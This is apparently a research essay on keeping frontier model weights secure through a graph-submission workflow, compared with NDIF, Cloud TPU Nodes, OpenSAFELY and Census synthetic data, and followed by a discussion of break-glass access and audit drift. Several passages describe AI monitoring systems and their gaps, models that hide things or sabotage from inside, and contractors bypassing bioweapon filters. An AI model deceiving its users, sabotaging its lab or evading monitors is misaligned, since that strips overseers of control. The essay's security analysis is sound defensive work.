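Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service mainly because large models are hard to run. They examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the models studied with the best available. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent. Much better open models existed by then, so they suggest that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them.

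The paper's benchmarks support this argument. When researchers loaded a model themselves, the setup time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. On NDIF, setup time was negligible because the model was already loaded. Sending an experiment over the network added a delay that was roughly the same for all model sizes. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, remote execution was faster overall for those with about 3 billion or more. Submitting a graph can therefore save time for a researcher who would otherwise have to set up the model alone. A researcher at a frontier laboratory would gain much less, because she already has colleagues who keep the model running.

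The whole experiment should run beside the model because sending activations over a network is slow. Petals, an older system, sends the model's activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. It was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary text prediction but much slower at experiments that alter activations. The test network carried about 60 megabytes per second, so the gigabyte of activations from the earlier example of eight long prompts would take about 17 seconds in each direction.

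These benchmarks measured time, not how many experiments passed the fake-tensor check and then failed on the real model. They also can't show whether the design keeps weights secret, because anyone can download the weights of an open model. NDIF gave users a copy of the shared model's parameters to work with, so they couldn't change the shared model itself. That protects other users' experiments, but it doesn't prevent theft, because a thief only needs a copy.

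Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues said that companies could technically adopt the system for proprietary models, and encouraged them to. They also described Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool from 2021 that let researchers inspect large models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code. Because that code could interfere with other people's work, every user needed a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. With graphs, many researchers could share one loaded model, so a laboratory might have reason to prefer them even if it weren't worried about theft.

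### From graphs back to Python

NNsight has since stopped relying on the graph. The NNsight page for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, tells users to write ordinary Python, which can run on a laptop or on NDIF. The difference is easiest to see in an experiment that makes a choice:

```
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[40].output
    if hidden.norm() > 1000:
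        hidden[:] = 0
    answer = model.output.save()
```

Recording this block as a graph would fail at the if-statement, as it did for the training step with the skipped update. According to NNsight's guide for AI agents, ordinary if-statements have worked since version 0.5. The library now extracts the block's code, compiles it as Python and runs it in a separate thread. When the code reads the output of layer 40, the thread waits until the model has computed it, so the if-statement gets an actual number.

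For remote experiments, the library has to send this code to the server. An earlier version sent it as bytecode, the compiled form that the Python interpreter runs. A pull request (a proposed change) to NNsight replaces bytecode with source code so that the researcher and the server can use different versions of Python. The need for compatibility doesn't explain why the developers gave up graphs. The most likely reason is convenience, since the documentation presents ordinary Python as the library's main attraction.

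Running real code can also fail in new ways. According to the guide, the code must read layers in the order the model computes them. If it asks for layer 5 and then layer 2, it waits for something that has already happened, and the run gets stuck or stops with an error. If a loop over generated words has no upper limit, the library never runs the lines after it and gives only a warning. Both faults should appear on a small model as they would on a large one, so a proxy would catch them.

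This was probably a good tradeoff for a service with open models. NDIF has to keep one user's code from damaging the service or other users' work, and it can do that without keeping the weights secret. In a Weight Enclave, the same change would let research code run as Python beside the weights again, which graphs are meant to prevent.

The change is still a bad sign for the workflow. The developers had a working graph system that covered all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations and was already in use on large models. Their users were interpretability researchers, whose experiments are among the easiest to express as graphs. Even so, the developers moved to ordinary code once they no longer had to keep the graph.

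### The Cloud TPU that users could not log in to

Google had made a similar move in 2021, for a much larger group of customers. Its cloud service rents out TPUs, and each group of TPUs is attached to a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data and instructions. In the older design, called a TPU Node, the customer rented a separate machine that communicated with the host over the network. SkyPilot's *Cloud TPU*, a guide to running jobs on the service, describes the host as inaccessible.

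TensorFlow on the customer's machine turned the program into a graph and sent it to a remote server. *Large-Scale Discrete Fourier Transform on TPUs* (2020) explains that the server divided the graph between the TPUs and an ordinary processor, compiled the TPU part with the XLA compiler, and loaded the result onto the chips. This is close to the protected half of the workflow, except that Google had no gate to inspect the graph, and customers were running their own models and could request any value.

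Hugging Face's *Training on TPU with TensorFlow* explains that on TPU Nodes, the remote host couldn't read files on the customer's machine, so any program that loaded its training data from there failed. Customers had to put the data in Google's cloud storage or fit all of it in memory. Two of Hugging Face's functions for preparing data also failed, because they used Python to read examples from the local disk. The guide calls TPU Nodes more confusing and harder to debug than the newer design and advises readers to avoid them if possible.

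The guide also recommends something very like a proxy test, in which users compile their code with XLA on an ordinary processor or a GPU and train for a few steps before using a TPU. This exposes code that XLA can't compile, and a common example is a training loss that ignores some tokens. Ordinary PyTorch code picks out the tokens that count and averages their losses. XLA can't compile this because the number of tokens left depends on the data. The guide's solution is to multiply the unwanted losses by zero and divide the total by the number of wanted tokens. With losses of 2, 4, 3 and 7, of which the last doesn't count, that gives 9 divided by 3, the correct average. But it fails if the unwanted loss is infinite, for the same reason as in the skipped update, and a few trial steps could easily miss this.

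Google introduced TPU VMs on 1 June 2021, letting customers log in to the host with full administrator rights and run their programs there. Spiridonov (2021) gave Google's reasons in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier*. Customers could now write and debug a model line by line on one machine before moving to many. They could install any software, use local storage and run their own code while feeding in data. Programs no longer had to make round trips across the data centre's network, and some customers could stop paying for extra machines to supply data.

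Several early customers described their gains in the post. Gridspace, which analyses phone calls, said its training ran twice as fast on TPUs of the same size. Keno Fischer of Julia Computing wanted models to interact with scientific simulations running on the host, but the network had been too slow for that. TechRadar's *Google Cloud wants to make it a lot easier to run massive ML workloads* reports that when Google later made the service generally available, it cited better debugging and kinds of training that the old design couldn't support, including distributed reinforcement learning.

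That last example matters for the workflow because a laboratory might want to keep only the model inside the enclave and run the reinforcement learning loop outside it. The network would probably slow a language model that writes thousands of tokens between exchanges less than a game-playing agent that exchanges data at every move, but a laboratory should measure this before relying on it.

Google's post is an advertisement that quotes only satisfied customers. It has no figures for how many jobs failed under the old design or how long debugging took. It also describes several improvements together, so we can't tell how many customers would have switched for easier debugging alone. Gridspace, for example, might have been just as satisfied with a faster machine that it couldn't log in to.

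Still, Google never went back to indirect access. Hugging Face notes that the fourth generation of TPUs was available only with direct access. In March 2026, documentation from Pulumi (2026), a maker of cloud management software, marked its support for TPU Nodes as deprecated and due for removal. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* show that the company was still extending TPU VMs in June 2026, letting customers manage them with the same tools as its other machines. Google Cloud's *TPU resources in Compute Engine* lists debugging among the uses of direct access.

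Google abandoned the locked host but kept the graph. XLA is still mandatory on TPUs, so customers on TPU VMs still have to write code that compiles. But their Python now runs next to the compiled program and can load data, inspect results and decide what to run next. Google also kept developing systems that send programs to remote servers. *Pathways* (2022) describes one for coordinating thousands of chips. The user's program registers its traced computations with a central manager, and servers compile them in the background. The program doesn't name particular chips, so the system can move it to others and adapt it automatically.

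People therefore seem willing to tolerate compiling code into graphs, at least when it makes their programs faster. They were less willing to do without a login. The workflow requires both and, unlike TPU Nodes, would also limit what researchers get back.

### Dummy patients and real records

NDIF and Google did not have to hide the model from the person running the code, but OpenSAFELY does have to hide its data. This British system, led by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, lets researchers analyse the medical records of most people in England without browsing them. It began in 2020 with studies of COVID-19 and has since expanded to other subjects.

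An analyst defines which patients the study needs and which facts about them, such as age, vaccinations and hospital admissions. The software can generate dummy patient records with the same columns, and the analyst writes and tests the code on those. The finished code then runs on the real records inside the secure environment where they are stored. Trained people check the results before anyone may take them out.

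The dummy data plays the same role as a model with random weights. It has the right columns and data types, so it exposes misspelled names and programs that don't run, but it lacks the patterns of real records. Suppose an analyst compares death rates in 50 small groups. Each group has a few deaths in the dummy data, but one has none in the real data, so a line of code that divides by the number of deaths fails. Real records also contain mistakes that the analyst may not have thought to include in the dummy data, such as a vaccination dated before the patient was born.

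OpenSAFELY lets analysts submit ordinary scripts, in languages such as R and Python, instead of graphs. The scripts run in containers, which are isolated packages of approved software. The records stay safe because the scripts run in a closed environment and people check the output. The draft SL5 standard doesn't require graphs either.

OpenSAFELY can also give researchers more debugging information than the strictest form of the workflow. Approved researchers can view summary results and logs inside the secure environment before their release. A laboratory could copy this by letting researchers read longer logs in a supervised room. They would remember some of what they saw, but they could not memorise much of a model with a trillion weights.

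Checking outputs by hand works well for medical tables because a trained person knows what to look for. A table that shows one patient with a rare disease in a small town is an obvious problem. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose one table reports 212 patients aged 18 to 65 who spent 1,340 days in hospital, and another reports 211 patients aged 18 to 64 who spent 1,309 days. Subtracting one from the other shows that the only 65-year-old spent 31 days in hospital. A checker who compares the tables can spot this, and rounding the numbers largely prevents it.

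The same method would be much weaker for model weights, because a statistic about layer 12 doesn't describe a person and contains no numbers that must be withheld for being too small. A laboratory that copied OpenSAFELY's output checks would still need its own output budget.

The two systems also face different threats. Output checkers look mainly for accidents and for careless or overly curious analysts. OpenSAFELY publishes analysts' code and a log of their jobs, which discourages misuse and lets outsiders see what ran. A laboratory could hardly publish its research code, but it could keep the same log internally. If it also logged tests on the stand-in, it could see how often code that worked there failed on the real system.

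### Synthetic records with a final check

The US Census Bureau has tried to give researchers a more realistic stand-in. Federal law forbids the Bureau to release records that identify people or businesses, so for some data, including a survey of household income linked to tax and benefit records, it has produced synthetic files. Its statisticians fit models to the confidential records and use those models to generate artificial records with similar patterns. Researchers develop an analysis on the synthetic file, then ask the Bureau for validation, in which the same program is run on the confidential file and staff review the results before releasing them.

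Unlike dummy patients, synthetic records can suggest what the answer will be, but they can also mislead, because they contain only the patterns that the statisticians' models captured. Suppose a training course raises wages by 8 percent for workers under 30 but not for older workers, and a quarter of the trainees are under 30. If the model allows for an effect of training but not for a difference by age, the synthetic file will show a rise of about 2 percent for everyone. The researcher's program will run without errors on both the synthetic and the real file but give different answers.

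A proxy model can mislead a researcher in the same way. Census statisticians have an advantage because they build the stand-in from the protected records and can improve it where it fails. A laboratory could similarly train a small model to imitate the protected one. That might be a better proxy than an unrelated open model, but it would also reveal some of what the protected model has learned.

Validation is much easier to fit into this kind of research than into debugging. An economist may spend months on an analysis and need only a few runs on the real data, so a delay on each run matters far less than it would to someone debugging code.

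The Bureau also doesn't expect the synthetic files to serve everyone. Researchers whose questions the files can't answer can apply, if they have an approved project, to analyse the confidential records directly under supervision in secure research data centres. This option is slow and restrictive. A laboratory would similarly have to choose who gets direct access to the weights.

### What the lasting arrangements had in common

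| System | Stand-in | What users submit | What became of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight and NDIF | Model skeleton without weights | A graph at first, now Python code | Remote runs continued, but the graph gave way to code |
| Older Cloud TPU | The user's own processor or GPU | A TensorFlow graph | Google replaced the locked host with direct access |
| OpenSAFELY | Dummy patients | Ordinary scripts | The barrier stayed as the system expanded |
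| Census Bureau | Synthetic records | Ordinary analysis programs | The confidential files stayed closed, with supervised access in secure centres |

The barriers lasted where they protected something from the people using the system. Google's customers owned the models they ran on TPUs, and NDIF's users could download the models themselves if they had the hardware, so there was little reason to keep the barriers once ordinary Python or a login became possible. But patients and businesses have a strong interest in keeping their records private, which outweighs the inconvenience to analysts.

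By that measure, the workflow has a decent chance of surviving at a laboratory that really believes someone may steal its weights. But the pressure to relax the rules would be stronger than in a health service, which puts the laboratory somewhere between Google and OpenSAFELY. The laboratory owns the weights, so it can relax its rules without asking patients or changing a law, and it competes with laboratories that may not have such rules.

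The requirement to submit graphs seems less likely to last than the separation between researchers and the protected material. OpenSAFELY and the Census Bureau protect confidential data while accepting ordinary programs, and NNsight moved from graphs to code even though its service stayed remote. A laboratory that wants researchers to accept the workflow might therefore let them submit ordinary code to a tightly isolated machine, with the same limit on outputs. It would lose much of its protection against a program crafted to attack the software running beside the weights. OpenSAFELY can probably accept that risk because its users are known researchers with published code. A laboratory defending against the most capable states, which might control a researcher's account, would have more reason to insist on graphs.

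## When is direct access to the weights granted, and how do exceptions spread?

A laboratory that allows only compiled graphs will still run into problems that graphs handle badly, and someone will then ask for a live session on the machines that hold the weights. The most obvious reason to ask is a stalled training run. If a run on 16,384 chips stops and each chip costs $2 an hour, the laboratory loses about $33,000 an hour while engineers look for the cause. Sometimes they need to inspect the weights themselves, as Meta's engineers did when they traced 32 corrupted weights to one faulty machine.

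Researchers will also ask for direct access when no stand-in model reproduces a fault. The compiler bug behind some of Claude's bad answers in 2025 was such a fault. But its behaviour changed when debugging tools were on, so a live session might have helped less than the person asking for it would expect.

A launch deadline is the weakest reason for granting direct access to the weights. It makes the slower route less attractive but doesn't make direct access technically necessary. The laboratory also chose the date itself, and it will have another deadline with the next model.

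The strongest reason to grant direct access to the weights is an urgent safety investigation. If a model already in use seems to be hiding something from its users, investigators don't know what they are looking for, so each step depends on the last. Work like this is the hardest to export as compiled graphs. Delay could also harm people outside the laboratory. But the draft SL5 standard treats misaligned models as a form of insider threat, so the investigators would at least want to avoid using the suspect model as an assistant during the session.

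### Breaking the glass, step by step

Break-glass access, named after the pane over a fire alarm, lets someone override the normal access rules in an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual hospital version, in which a clinician has to give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later. Hospitals review access afterward because a patient may die waiting for permission. A laboratory can usually wait longer, and it can't recover stolen weights by reviewing a log, so it has good reason to involve a second person before access begins.

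The closest published procedure at a frontier laboratory is in Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections. It governs all employee access to weights, not only emergencies. Under the workflow, a similar procedure could become the emergency route:

1. The researcher identifies herself with a physical security key and writes a justification. A useful one would name the failed job, the tests she has run on the proxy and the values she needs to see.
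2. A second person approves the request when she makes it. The draft SL5 standard requires a custodian from the highest of its five staff clearance levels to take part in authorising any operation on the weights.
3. The access times out automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also made people with privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour.
4. The machine records every command and output in a place that the session can't alter.
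5. Somebody who neither requested nor approved the session reads the record.
6. Operators cancel the credentials, wipe the machine and replace any key that the session may have exposed. They can't take back anything the researcher has memorised or copied.

The first three steps follow the rules published by Anthropic and in the draft. The details of the last three are what a careful laboratory would presumably add.

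Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual authorisation with split knowledge, so that neither of the two custodians holds a usable key. For the four-bit key 1011, one custodian could hold the random number 0110 and the other 1101. Writing a 1 where the two numbers differ and a 0 where they match gives 1011. Either number alone is useless, because it could be combined with some other number to produce any possible key. A real key might have 256 bits, but the method is the same. The protected program should combine the two numbers itself, because otherwise somebody would have the whole key after the first approved session.

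The US government security catalogue that the draft builds on recommends that organisations consider rotating dual-authorisation duties to make collusion harder. It also advises them to weigh the risks of requiring dual authorisation when public safety needs an immediate response. That concern could apply to some safety investigations, but it is unlikely to apply to a stalled training run.

The draft bans interactive coding in Weight Enclaves and makes no exception for emergencies. Two custodians could authorise a signed program that reads the weights, but not a live session such as a Python prompt.

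A laboratory that follows the draft would therefore need a different emergency route. It could keep reviewers on call who can sign a new graph within minutes, or temporarily raise a researcher's output allowance. In the example of the router with the invalid loss, quick signing would have got all three submissions through in an afternoon. It would help much less with an open-ended safety investigation, which might need fifty brief inspections of the model in a day.

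### What hospital staff did with an override

Hospitals have the best records of how people use an override. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used the exception mechanism too often, and too widely, for the uses to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit, although they thought the reasons recorded in it could help hospitals reduce the need for overrides. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated the auditing problem and found that a full audit would be infeasible at a large hospital, and that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

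The most detailed numbers come from *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, in which Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues examined five years of logs from a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists see patients' genetic reports, but the hospital's system let other staff open them too. In May 2009 it began warning those staff about the law and the possible consequences, though they could still open a report immediately if they chose or wrote a reason.

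| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Attempts by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Attempts by other staff | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts by other staff that succeeded | 842 | 3,071 |
| Share of successful accesses by other staff | 84% | 84% |

The warning made a difference, since staff outside the group gave up on 45 percent of their attempts. In 93 percent of those cases they closed the browser instead of pressing the decline button, and some may have thought the window was a mistake.

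Most successful accesses to genetic reports still came through overrides. Authorised staff accounted for only 16 percent, the same share as before the warning. Total attempts rose from 55 to 144 a month, but the number of available reports grew slightly faster, so the increase doesn't show that the rule was weakening. The three people with the most overrides also became no more willing to ignore the warning. They went ahead 58, 50 and 77 percent of the time in the first two years, and 58, 51 and 74 percent in the next two.

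In Porto, then, the override was routine from the beginning, probably because the official list didn't match who needed the reports. One of the three heaviest users overrode the rule 131 times, each time choosing the reason that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. Nobody stopped this person if they were wrong, or corrected the list in almost four years if they were right.

This evidence comes from one hospital, with no comparison group, and staff there could override with a click, without a colleague's approval. Requiring a second approver would surely have prevented many of the 3,071 overrides, but that colleague might also have approved 131 identical requests.

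### How approval becomes routine

The best-known account of how organisations get used to departing from their own rules is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe flight made the damage seem a little more acceptable, and they came to expect it rather than treat it as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed procedure, so a laboratory can't assume that paperwork will protect it. After a hundred approved sessions in which nothing went wrong, the next one is easier to approve, even if nobody has checked whether the first hundred were necessary.

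It can be hard to tell this kind of drift from sensible correction. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. Its new policy extended the limit to six months, and the company explained that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a good reason, but an organisation that was slowly lowering its standards could give the same one.

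Anthropic's February 2026 risk report offers more direct evidence that people stop paying attention when almost everything they review is harmless. Anthropic assessed how well employees check the commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks to run. The checks appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thought this was probably because so few reviews turn up anything malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes without asking. These employees were approving a stream of small commands, so someone who approves two weight sessions a month should do better, though someone who approves twenty a day may not.

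AI could take over much of the reviewing that overwhelmed the hospitals. Anthropic described a system in which one model flags about 10,000 suspicious items a week in employees' use of Claude Code. A second model removes common false alarms and a third summarises the rest, leaving a researcher to read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The first model caught 91 percent of the attacks in a test with 187 invented cases, but the test left out the second model, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have reached a human. According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that its offline monitoring still misses some employees and some usage on sensitive clusters, which limits the usefulness of recording sessions.

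### The insiders Anthropic took out of its standard

A laboratory can also deal with an awkward rule by changing what it covers. Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, eight days before putting the standard into effect with Claude Opus 4, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

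Because "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill, the change means that the standard would protect against fewer people each time the laboratory let someone else request a break-glass session. A researcher who could only submit graphs would arguably be a basic insider, whom the standard covers. The right to request a session would make her a sophisticated insider, whom it doesn't cover.

Anthropic gives its reasons for the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One of the dangers that triggered ASL-3 was that a model might help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic also argued that the few employees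 capable of stealing the model would hardly change the risk. The other danger was an AI that could do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's main worry there was that the AI would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it. The change is listed as a minor revision in the company's version history.

Critics disputed both reasons. A thief might want the model for its commercial value and then let it spread, and a model that could automate junior research would speed up the work of whoever stole it. Critics also doubted that the change was minor, since outsiders didn't know how many employees could request access. The standard still required protection against criminal groups, which often get in by hacking an employee. If that employee has access to the weights, it is hard to see how a company can be well protected against the criminals but not against the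 employee.

The standard still covers corporate espionage teams, which *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* takes to include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own cloud services.

The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic would have failed the older version of its standard. If the company wasn't ready, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to set up. The policy's example is an isolated network used only to store the weights. The two had to share their plan with the board and with the trust that oversees the company. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic needed such measures.

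In February 2026 Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders, and against the most capable state attackers, would take more security investment than it had so far achieved. Its earlier reasons for leaving these insiders out were about whether the protection was necessary, not whether the company could provide it. Both explanations may be true, but the later one makes the critics' suspicion more plausible. If Anthropic couldn't protect against these insiders in February 2026, it probably couldn't nine months earlier either. That doesn't prove it broke its policy, because the older wording left room for argument about how much protection was enough.

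The July 2026 policy abandons fixed lists of controls for future models. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid. For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use it to cause catastrophic harm. This would mean controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to follow this or its other industry recommendations unilaterally. It does plan to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. thezvi criticises the rewrite as a whole, arguing that it broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

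Anthropic published the 2025 change with a date and a marked-up text, and critics were arguing about it within days. But the change brought the standard closer to what the company could do, just before the company had to meet it. The internal rules for emergency sessions would come under the same pressure before every launch, and nobody outside the company would see the edits.

### Safety valve or side door?

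Supporters of a sanctioned override argue that people will get around a rule that makes their work impossible, and that it is better if they do so on the record. Ferreira and colleagues start by observing that hospital staff frequently circumvent access rules to do their jobs. This would be harder in an enclave, since a borrowed password doesn't remove a physical limit on outgoing data. A researcher could still build a "diagnostic" that returns far more than its name suggests, or approve a colleague's vague request in return for the same favour. Such workarounds are worse than an honest emergency session because they appear in the log as ordinary work.

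The opposing argument is that an attacker will use the route with the weakest rules. Someone who has taken over a researcher's account needs only a believable emergency, and may be able to create one. An attacker who knows how the proxy and the protected model differ can easily write a graph that works on the proxy and fails on the protected model. They can then submit it, report a fault that nobody can reproduce, and ask for a session to investigate.

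A recent failure at Anthropic shows how this can happen, though nobody directly accessed or took any weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw in the platforms where they worked to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

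People can also use a weaker set of rules by accident. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from unintentionally running agents with reduced protections. It has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

A laboratory can keep most of the benefit of an override by having a custodian run the session for the researcher who requested it. The custodian would type the commands while the researcher watched and suggested what to look at next, and the usual limit on outputs would still apply. An attacker who controlled the researcher's account would then have to persuade the custodian to type each command. The protection is incomplete because a custodian might type a harmful line without understanding it. These sessions would also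 take up a lot of custodians' time, which is tolerable for two sessions a month but impossible for twenty a day.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues already requires some of this supervision. At least two authorised people must be present in the physically protected areas at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance must have a continuous escort. Even a supervised live session may be too risky against the attackers the draft was written to address, in which case quick signing would be the better emergency route. The case for some kind of live override is much stronger at lower security levels.

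### Which limits would have worked in Porto?

No laboratory appears to have published a trial of quotas or other limits on emergency access to weights, but the Porto logs allow a rough estimate of the effect each limit would have had there.

A quota on overrides would have failed badly, because it would have blocked accesses whether or not the patients needed them. In 2011 and 2012, one of the three heaviest users overrode the rule about 45 times a year, nearly always citing urgency. A limit of 12 a year would have blocked almost three quarters of those accesses. In a laboratory, a hard quota would similarly restrict whoever had the most difficult bugs. A better rule would let the third request in a quarter go ahead but require a senior engineer to find out why the approved tools keep falling short.

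Automatic expiry limits the damage from any one session, but it wouldn't have helped with someone who clicked through the warning 131 times. It matters more for standing exceptions, such as permission for a debugging program to return whole activation vectors, but it does little if renewal is a formality. Suppose a laboratory grants four standing exceptions a month and reviews each one monthly. If reviewers renew 95 percent of them, an exception lasts 20 months on average, and the laboratory eventually has about 80 open at once. If they renew only half, the average falls to two months and the total to about eight. Renewal should therefore require new evidence that the fault still exists and that nobody has found another way to study it.

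Public figures on how long exceptions last in practice are hard to find. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it still had work to do on reducing exceptions to its controls and improving its metrics for whether staff resolve them on time, but it gave no numbers.

Publishing access counts would have quickly exposed the problem in Porto, because anyone who saw that 84 percent of accesses were overrides would have questioned the list. A laboratory might not want attackers to know how often it opens its enclave, but it could tell its own staff. Anthropic's policy already requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It could also show them the number of sessions, the reasons for them and the oldest exception still open. The counts should include rejected requests and temporary increases in output limits, or people will be tempted to move their exceptions into a category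 that isn't counted.

The most promising way to limit exceptions is to remove the need for each one. In Porto, staff justified 891 overrides by saying they belonged to the authorised group, and another 525 by saying they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If those claims were true, correcting the list of authorised staff and letting doctors read results they had ordered would have removed 46 percent of all overrides. Røstad similarly argues in a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), that access rules should follow the way care actually happens.

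A laboratory could end every emergency session by deciding whether to add a tool that would make the next one unnecessary. For example, if a custodian opened a session to find the gap between router scores, the laboratory could add a signed program that returns the gap for each layer, then refuse further sessions for the same purpose. In October 2024, Anthropic described a similar plan to give researchers easy-to-use tools without direct access to the weights. The list of approved tools would keep growing, though, and each one adds code that runs beside the weights. A tool should therefore return only what the original session needed, and the laboratory should remove it if nobody uses it for a few months.

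## How much research time does the workflow cost?

Exceptions are tempting because the approved route is slow. The delay depends on how many times an experiment goes through the gate and how long each pass takes. No laboratory appears to have published either number, so any estimate has to start from assumed figures.

Suppose an experiment contains 20 bugs. With direct access to the weights, the researcher fixes each in 5 minutes, for a total of 100 minutes. Under the workflow, a bug that shows up on the proxy also takes 5 minutes, but one that appears only on the protected model requires a 3-hour submission.

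```
proxy catches 90%:   18 × 5   + 2 × 180    =  450 minutes
proxy catches 99%:   19.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 180  =  135 minutes
```

(A fifth of a bug means one escaped bug in every five experiments.)

Each bug that the proxy tests miss adds 175 minutes, so the workflow takes 350 extra minutes in the first case and 35 in the second. Halving the turnaround would help about as much as halving the number of missed bugs. But the share of missed bugs is the most important number in the model, because a laboratory can reduce it by improving its proxy tests without weakening security, while a faster gate may check less.

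The rate could be much higher than 10 percent. Wen and colleagues first found 34 percent of their training problems in full runs, and at that rate the experiment would take 21.5 hours. But smaller tests could have triggered many of those faults, so 34 percent is probably too high for research code.

The model assumes one submission per bug, which is too optimistic, since the invalid router loss took three. It also counts waiting as work, which overstates the researcher's effort. If each submission takes only 20 minutes of her attention, she spends 130 minutes working in the 90 percent case, although the result still takes 450 minutes.

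### Where three hours might go

Compilation could account for a good part of the time the workflow takes. According to PyTorch, the first compilation takes seconds to minutes for common models and 30 minutes to a few hours for larger ones. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), which measured how long a model-serving program takes to start, found that compile time grows with the number and complexity of a model's layers. A researcher used to a small stand-in model will therefore underestimate how long the protected model takes to compile.

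The best breakdown of a whole job comes from *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers a typical 128-GPU training job for Meta's recommendation models. Of the job's 151.5 minutes, 6 went to waiting for machines, 15 to starting the training program and 30 to compiling, for a total of 51. The same 51 minutes would be 0.2 percent of a three-week language model run, but 91 percent of the total time for an interpretability experiment that needs five minutes of computing.

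Much of this delay is avoidable. On a smaller test model, Ding and colleagues cut compilation from 2,050 seconds to 254. The largest reduction came from choosing settings for GPU routines in advance, so the compiler no longer had to search for them in every job. They also began compiling with a made-up batch of data, because the compiler needs only the right shapes and data types. A laboratory could do the same to compile a graph outside the enclave while the gate is checking it.

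Queueing time is harder to predict. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that on a university cluster in autumn 2024, the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, even though the cluster was using only 29 percent of its computing capacity. A frontier laboratory has far more chips, so its waits may be very different. But someone with an interactive session queues once and then keeps the chips, while someone using the workflow may have to queue again for every new attempt. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping the protected model loaded and running many people's graphs on it, as NDIF did with open models.

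Human review time varies the most. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving language models. In the most recent period, the median change took 1.04 days to merge in one project and 0.62 days in the other, but the slowest tenth took more than two weeks in both. Checking a graph against a list of operations should be quicker than judging whether a change belongs in a large program. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median wait for an AI reviewer to start was one to five minutes.

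The table shows the total time for the 20-bug experiment at three turnaround times. A half-hour turnaround would require an automatic gate and fast compilation, while 24 hours is roughly how long human review takes in the slower of those two projects.

| Time per submission | Proxy catches 66% | Proxy catches 90% | Proxy catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.75 hours |
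| 3 hours | 21.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 2.25 hours |
| 24 hours | 164 hours | 49.5 hours | 6.5 hours |

With direct access, the figure would be 1 hour and 40 minutes throughout. A laboratory could tolerate a slow gate if its proxy tests were excellent, or mediocre tests if its gate were fast. Without excellent tests or a fast gate, a day's debugging takes a week.

No published study seems to have measured how much less a machine-learning researcher discovers when feedback takes hours instead of minutes. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster used to develop language models, gives some indication of how much people rely on watching their jobs. Jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 percent of the GPU time, and jobs that failed accounted for only 0.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that people stop a run once they have learned enough or can see it going badly. If the enclave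 returned nothing until a run ended, many chips would be finishing runs that nobody wanted.

### What researchers get in return

Compiled code is often faster than eager code. At 1.5 times the eager speed, the low end of ezyang's typical range, a run that would have taken 17.5 hours finishes 350 minutes sooner. That is just enough to offset the extra debugging time in the 90 percent case, so a shorter run at that speed would lose time overall.

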